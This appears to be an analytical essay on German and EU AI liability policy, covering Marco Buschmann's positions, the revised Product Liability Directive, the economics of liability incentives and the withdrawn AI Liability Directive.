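On 2 February 2024, the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the AI Act. In a reaction the economics ministry published the same day (BMWK, 2024), Buschmann called it "a good day for innovation and for the fundamental rights in Europe" and said the Act struck the right balance between innovation and protection from risks. He added that governments would have to keep monitoring AI to preserve that balance.

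His ministry and the economics ministry had jointly represented Germany in the negotiations, so the results they highlighted are evidence of the government's priorities, not just his. Without mentioning liability, they stressed that the Act regulates products and leaves research free, that Germany had proposed the "sandboxes" in which companies can test innovations, and that German pressure had helped to limit the duties on general-purpose AI models.

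In a keynote in Berlin on 14 September 2023, *Law and Freedom in the Digital Age*, Buschmann argued as a classical liberal that the threshold for intervention by the state or the criminal courts should be high, online as well as offline. He rejected blanket retention of telecoms data and the Commission's plan to scan encrypted messages. The speech was about speech and surveillance, and he did not mention AI or product liability.

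In his keynote, Buschmann also promoted a planned law against digital violence. If an injured person wanted to know who wrote a post, a court could order the provider to preserve data about it, but would reveal the author only if it found the post unlawful. Buschmann was thus willing to let private claimants obtain evidence through a court, at least against anonymous authors, so the keynote was not an argument against liability.

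His interviews add little. In the FDP's *BUSCHMANN-Interview* (2023) of 15 January, he recommended taking "controllable risks" in digitalising the state. On 14 July, in another interview that the FDP republished, he defended a language AI for the courts. In a third, a week later, he compared businesses to Gulliver, tied down by many small threads of bureaucracy.

No public remark by Buschmann on the revised directive or on AI liability has come to light, though he gave many interviews and may have made one. His known remarks show that as minister he accepted binding rules for AI, wanted them balanced against innovation and disliked bureaucracy, but they do not amount to a doctrine on AI liability. His party later took a harder line. In the FDP's *Deutschland droht den Anschluss zu verlieren*, of 10 February 2025, its parliamentary leader Christian Dürr called for the AI Act to be reworked.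 Buschmann had left the ministry by then.

### The supply-chain letter

Buschmann did write about civil liability in connection with another EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. It requires large companies to address human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains, and the text agreed in the trilogue made them liable for breaches. On 1 February 2024, the day before Buschmann welcomed the AI Act, he and the finance minister announced that their ministries could not support this text. Germany would therefore abstain. Lindner and Buschmann (2024) acknowledged in *Trilog-Ergebnis zum Entwurf einer EU-Lieferkettenrichtlinie* that an abstention works like a "no" vote.

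Buschmann also explained the decision to colleagues abroad in an English letter, *Trilogue agreement on the proposal for a Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2024), which Estonia's justice ministry registered on 7 February. His first objection was to liability. The existing German Supply Chain Act had no liability rules, so the directive would add a burden, and its provisions on disclosure of evidence and limitation periods would increase it. The directive also covered a very wide range of business partners. The Commission could extend the duties later, so companies would not know what they might have to pay for. Buschmann feared that European companies would withdraw from developing countries and that less scrupulous competitors would replace them.

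He did not reject liability altogether, and he praised his ministry for making the rules more practical, for instance by limiting liability to breaches of provisions that protect third parties. The European Coalition for Corporate Justice, a campaign network, argued that these concessions made Germany's abstention outrageous, because negotiators had "heavily rewritten" the liability article to suit Germany. Its article was republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *European Coalition for Corporate Justice urges the Council to approve the CSDDD* (2024). The CSDDD still entered into force on 25 July 2024 (Brunk, *The Implementation of the EU Supply Chain Directive*, 2026).

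One passage in the letter comes close to arguing for liability. The agreement provided for fines based on turnover, with a maximum of at least 5%, and Buschmann questioned why such a strict rule was needed "alongside civil liability". This assumes that liability already provides some enforcement. But it is a single remark in a list of objections, and the letter also opposes the liability rules.

The AI Act allows even higher fines, of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, but only for prohibited practices. It sets lower rates for other breaches. Buschmann could therefore welcome it consistently, because he had objected that the supply-chain text lacked a clear exception for less serious cases.

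The letter is harder to reconcile with Germany's requests on product liability. In December 2022 the German delegation wanted to make evidence easier for claimants to obtain. Fourteen months later, in the letter, Buschmann counted the disclosure of evidence among the burdens on business. There are good reasons to treat the two laws differently. A manufacturer designs and tests its own product, while a clothing company has little control over a cotton farm several contracts away. The revised directive also extended an established liability, whereas supply-chain liability was largely new.

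The objection about unclear duties is a weaker basis for distinguishing the two laws, since "the safety that a person may expect" is also imprecise. The need for evidence is the same under both, because victims usually lack the records that the company holds. The principle that companies should be liable for what they control would explain most of the difference, but Buschmann did not state it.

### Rules before harm and payment after it

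The AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, imposes technical and organisational requirements on high-risk systems, and mainly requires transparency from low-risk ones. It places additional duties on particularly powerful general-purpose models. Authorities can act on a breach even if it has harmed nobody, whereas liability applies only once there is damage, and the injured person has to enforce it.

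Legislators who write rules in advance have to anticipate the danger. Most of the AI Act's requirements, for example, do not apply to a heating controller that is not on its list of high-risk systems. Liability does not depend on such a list, but it cannot stop a dangerous product from reaching the market, and money cannot make up for some injuries. The European Commission therefore presented its liability proposals as a complement to the AI Act, to compensate people harmed despite the preventive rules.

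From 9 December 2026, the manufacturer of an egg cooker and the provider of an AI system are subject to the same rules on defects. In the German debate of autumn 2026, some commentators still saw AI as largely outside the law. Winkelmann (2026), in *Gefahren von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a comment in the newspaper *taz*, complained that every egg cooker is regulated but AI is not, despite mounting warnings. This is no longer true of liability law, but the comparison has more force for safety before sale, where AI developers have much less experience than the makers of kitchen appliances.

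### Do companies that pay take more care?

The case for governing AI through liability rests on three premises: companies take more care when they must pay for harm, they know the risks of their products best, and courts can adapt the law as technology changes.

Liability should give companies a financial incentive to take care. Suppose an update to a heating controller has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would cause €50 million of damage, so the expected damage is €500,000. A thorough test would find the fault and costs €300,000. Testing saves the company money on average if it would have to pay for all the damage, but only adds to its costs if it would pay for none.

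Fault-based liability can create the same incentive, but only for precautions whose absence a court can recognise as careless. A judge is more likely to notice that a company skipped a standard test than that a slightly different design or a later release date would have been safer. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm caused by a defect whether or not it was careless, so it has a reason to consider these options itself.

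The incentive weakens if victims cannot prove their claims. If only half of the damage in the example led to successful claims, the company would expect to pay €250,000, less than the cost of the test. Shrishak (2023), in *Product Liability Directive*, a statement for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, called the revised directive a lost opportunity because it leaves the burden of proof with the victim. The presumptions discussed above partly answer this objection. A law from Buschmann's time in office also helps by letting consumer associations sue for compensation on behalf of many consumers since October 2023, though people with small, isolated losses will still often give up.

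Liability also gives no incentive to prevent damage it does not cover. If half of the €50 million fell on office buildings, the company would again expect to pay only €250,000 under the revised directive. The directive gives no incentive to prevent discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss. Other laws, including data protection and equal treatment law, may cover some of this harm, but German tort law allows recovery of purely financial loss only in narrow cases, for instance when the defendant broke a law meant to protect the victim. A company whose AI system gives thousands of people bad financial advice may therefore face few claims, even if their losses are great.

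A company can also lose no more than it owns. If the company in the example has assets of €20 million, it expects to lose at most €200,000 from the fault, so the test again costs more than it saves. Abolishing the old €85 million cap on personal injury claims does not help where the company would go bankrupt long before its liability reached that amount. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer can demand precautions or charge careless firms more. Germany requires such cover for medicines, but the revised directive does not require it for software. Insurers would also struggle to price AI risks without a record of past accidents.

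Insurance is not an answer for the worst cases either. The rest of Winkelmann's headline is about who is liable if AI wants to kill us. Compensation requires survivors, working courts and a defendant who can pay. Liability for smaller accidents might still encourage some of the precautions that prevent large ones, but a company that is very good at avoiding burst pipes may have done nothing about a different kind of danger. Catastrophic risks therefore need rules that apply before any harm occurs.

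Businesses have the opposite worry, that liability deters useful products. The DIHK (2025) argued that the reform shifts the balance one-sidedly against companies without a solid justification. The concern is real, because a manufacturer must pay for accidents its product causes but is not fully paid for preventing others. A driver-assistance system may prevent ten accidents for each one it causes, but buyers pay only for their own added safety, and the strangers it protects pay nothing.

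The defect requirement limits this effect, because an accident alone does not make a manufacturer liable, and the open-source exception protects volunteers. Uncertainty about what courts will expect is still a burden for a small company with a new kind of product. No one can yet say how large that burden is, because courts have not yet applied the new rules.

Companies know most about their products' test results, complaints and known bugs, but the business that uses a learning system may know more about how it behaves in a place its developer has never seen. This matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In *Wer haftet für KI-Agenten?* (Hauser, 2026), the lawyers Benedikt Flöter and Charlotte Petrasch stress that agents are not legal persons, so responsibility has to lie with people or companies. The revised directive places it mainly on manufacturers and suppliers, not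 on a business that merely uses an agent.

Shrishak warns that the development-risk defence could make safety research less attractive, because industry holds most of the data and computing power needed for it. If companies do not look for a flaw, they can later argue that nobody could have discovered it. The manufacturer's continuing control over its product reduces this problem but does not remove it, because research that nobody does cannot produce accessible knowledge. Germany could have excluded the defence for certain AI products in the public interest, but its bill keeps the defence for software.

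Liability law can adapt to new technology because courts can apply the standard of expected safety to products that nobody had imagined when legislators wrote it. People expect more of a navigation system today than they did twenty years ago, and courts can take that into account without an amendment. But it took new legislation to settle whether a downloaded program was a product. Courts can also adapt the law only when people bring cases, and there have been few in Germany.

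Together, the premises hold best for injuries and property damage that are fairly common, traceable to a product and small enough for its manufacturer to pay. This description fits burst pipes but not biased hiring, bad financial advice or catastrophes.

### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission published a second proposal, the *Richtlinie über KI-Haftung* (2022), or AI Liability Directive, on the same day as the product liability proposal. It addressed some of the harm that product liability leaves out. It would have made existing fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims over kinds of damage that only national law covers, without creating a new right to compensation.

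Suppose an AI system that screens job applications rejects a woman because of her age. Recruitment systems are high-risk under the AI Act. She would first have asked the employer or the system's provider for evidence about it. If they refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure, even before suing for damages, if she showed that her claim was plausible. If the defendant ignored the order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. The German delegation wanted this kind of access before trial for product liability but did not get it.

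A second presumption concerned causation. An applicant who had established a relevant breach of duty would also have had to show that the system's output caused her loss and that the breach had probably influenced the output. The court could then have presumed the causal link between the breach and the output, which is hidden inside the system. The defendant could have rebutted both presumptions. The disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems. The causation rules covered all AI systems, with stricter conditions for those that were not high-risk.

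Germany's state justice ministers supported this approach. In a resolution adopted at their conference on 25 and 26 May 2023, the Justizministerkonferenz's *Bericht der Länderarbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“* (2023), they called the AI Liability Directive a coherent answer to the difficulties of injured people and welcomed the Commission's decision not to propose liability for AI without either fault or a defect. German law imposes such liability on car keepers, who generally pay for accidents even if the car had no defect and the driver was not at fault. The report behind the resolution, the Länderarbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“'s *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, found no reason in the proposals to depart from the principles of German liability law.

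The state ministers were more critical of the revised Product Liability Directive. They thought it went very far in applying rules on disclosure and easier proof to all products, with or without AI. They asked Buschmann, as federal justice minister, to press for changes in Brussels, but it is unknown whether he did. The Council agreed its mandate less than three weeks after the request. The proposal the ministers preferred later failed, while the revised directive became law with these rules still applying to all products.

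The federal government's position on the AI Liability Directive is unclear. Its 2022 paper on product liability asked only for a clearer boundary between the two proposals. In June 2024, a subsidiary of the German AI companies' association urged the government to "continue" seeking protection for developers from disclosure duties, according to the Bundestag's Lobbyregister (2024). The wording suggests that the lobbyists thought the government already agreed with them, but this is weak evidence because lobbyists have reasons to imply agreement. In December 2024, a month after Buschmann left office, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) asked the justice ministry to help end the negotiations, according to its *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie* (2024).

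*EU Product Liability Directive* (Ebert, 2025) summarises critics' objections that the proposal was superfluous, created legal uncertainty and hindered innovation. The first objection had become stronger by then, because the revised Product Liability Directive already covered injuries and property damage from defective AI and made them easier to prove. That objection did not apply to the job applicant, whose losses the revised directive does not cover.

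In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. By December, Wendt (2025) had listed the withdrawal and the product liability reform as the starting point of a course on AI liability for German lawyers.

Wagner's argument for a single disclosure rule also counts against the withdrawn directive, which would have helped victims of high-risk AI but not people who had the same difficulty proving a claim over a chemical or a machine. Germany could adopt a single disclosure rule for fault-based claims without waiting for EU legislation.

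Until then, Shrishak's 2023 warning that people harmed by AI could be "left in a limbo" is partly right. The job applicant can still use German equal treatment law, which shifts the burden of proof once she presents facts that suggest discrimination. Data protection law may give her some information about an automated decision. But she has no general right to the system's test records, which may contain the best evidence. The owner of the office with burst pipes and anyone who loses only money are in a similar position.

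The AI Liability Directive would also have left a gap where an AI causes harm although it has no defect and the people involved were careful. If a shop's cleaning robot injures a visitor although it was as safe as people may expect and the shop used it properly, the visitor may get nothing. The publisher's summary of Beckers and Teubner's *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* states more broadly that nobody is liable for an AI's mistake if the people involved were careful, but under strict product liability even a careful manufacturer now pays for a defect. Beckers and Teubner would make those who use autonomous software answer for its actions, much as a principal answers for an agent. The withdrawn proposal would at least have required the Commission to review later whether some AI operators should be liable without fault and have to carry insurance, but no such review is now due.
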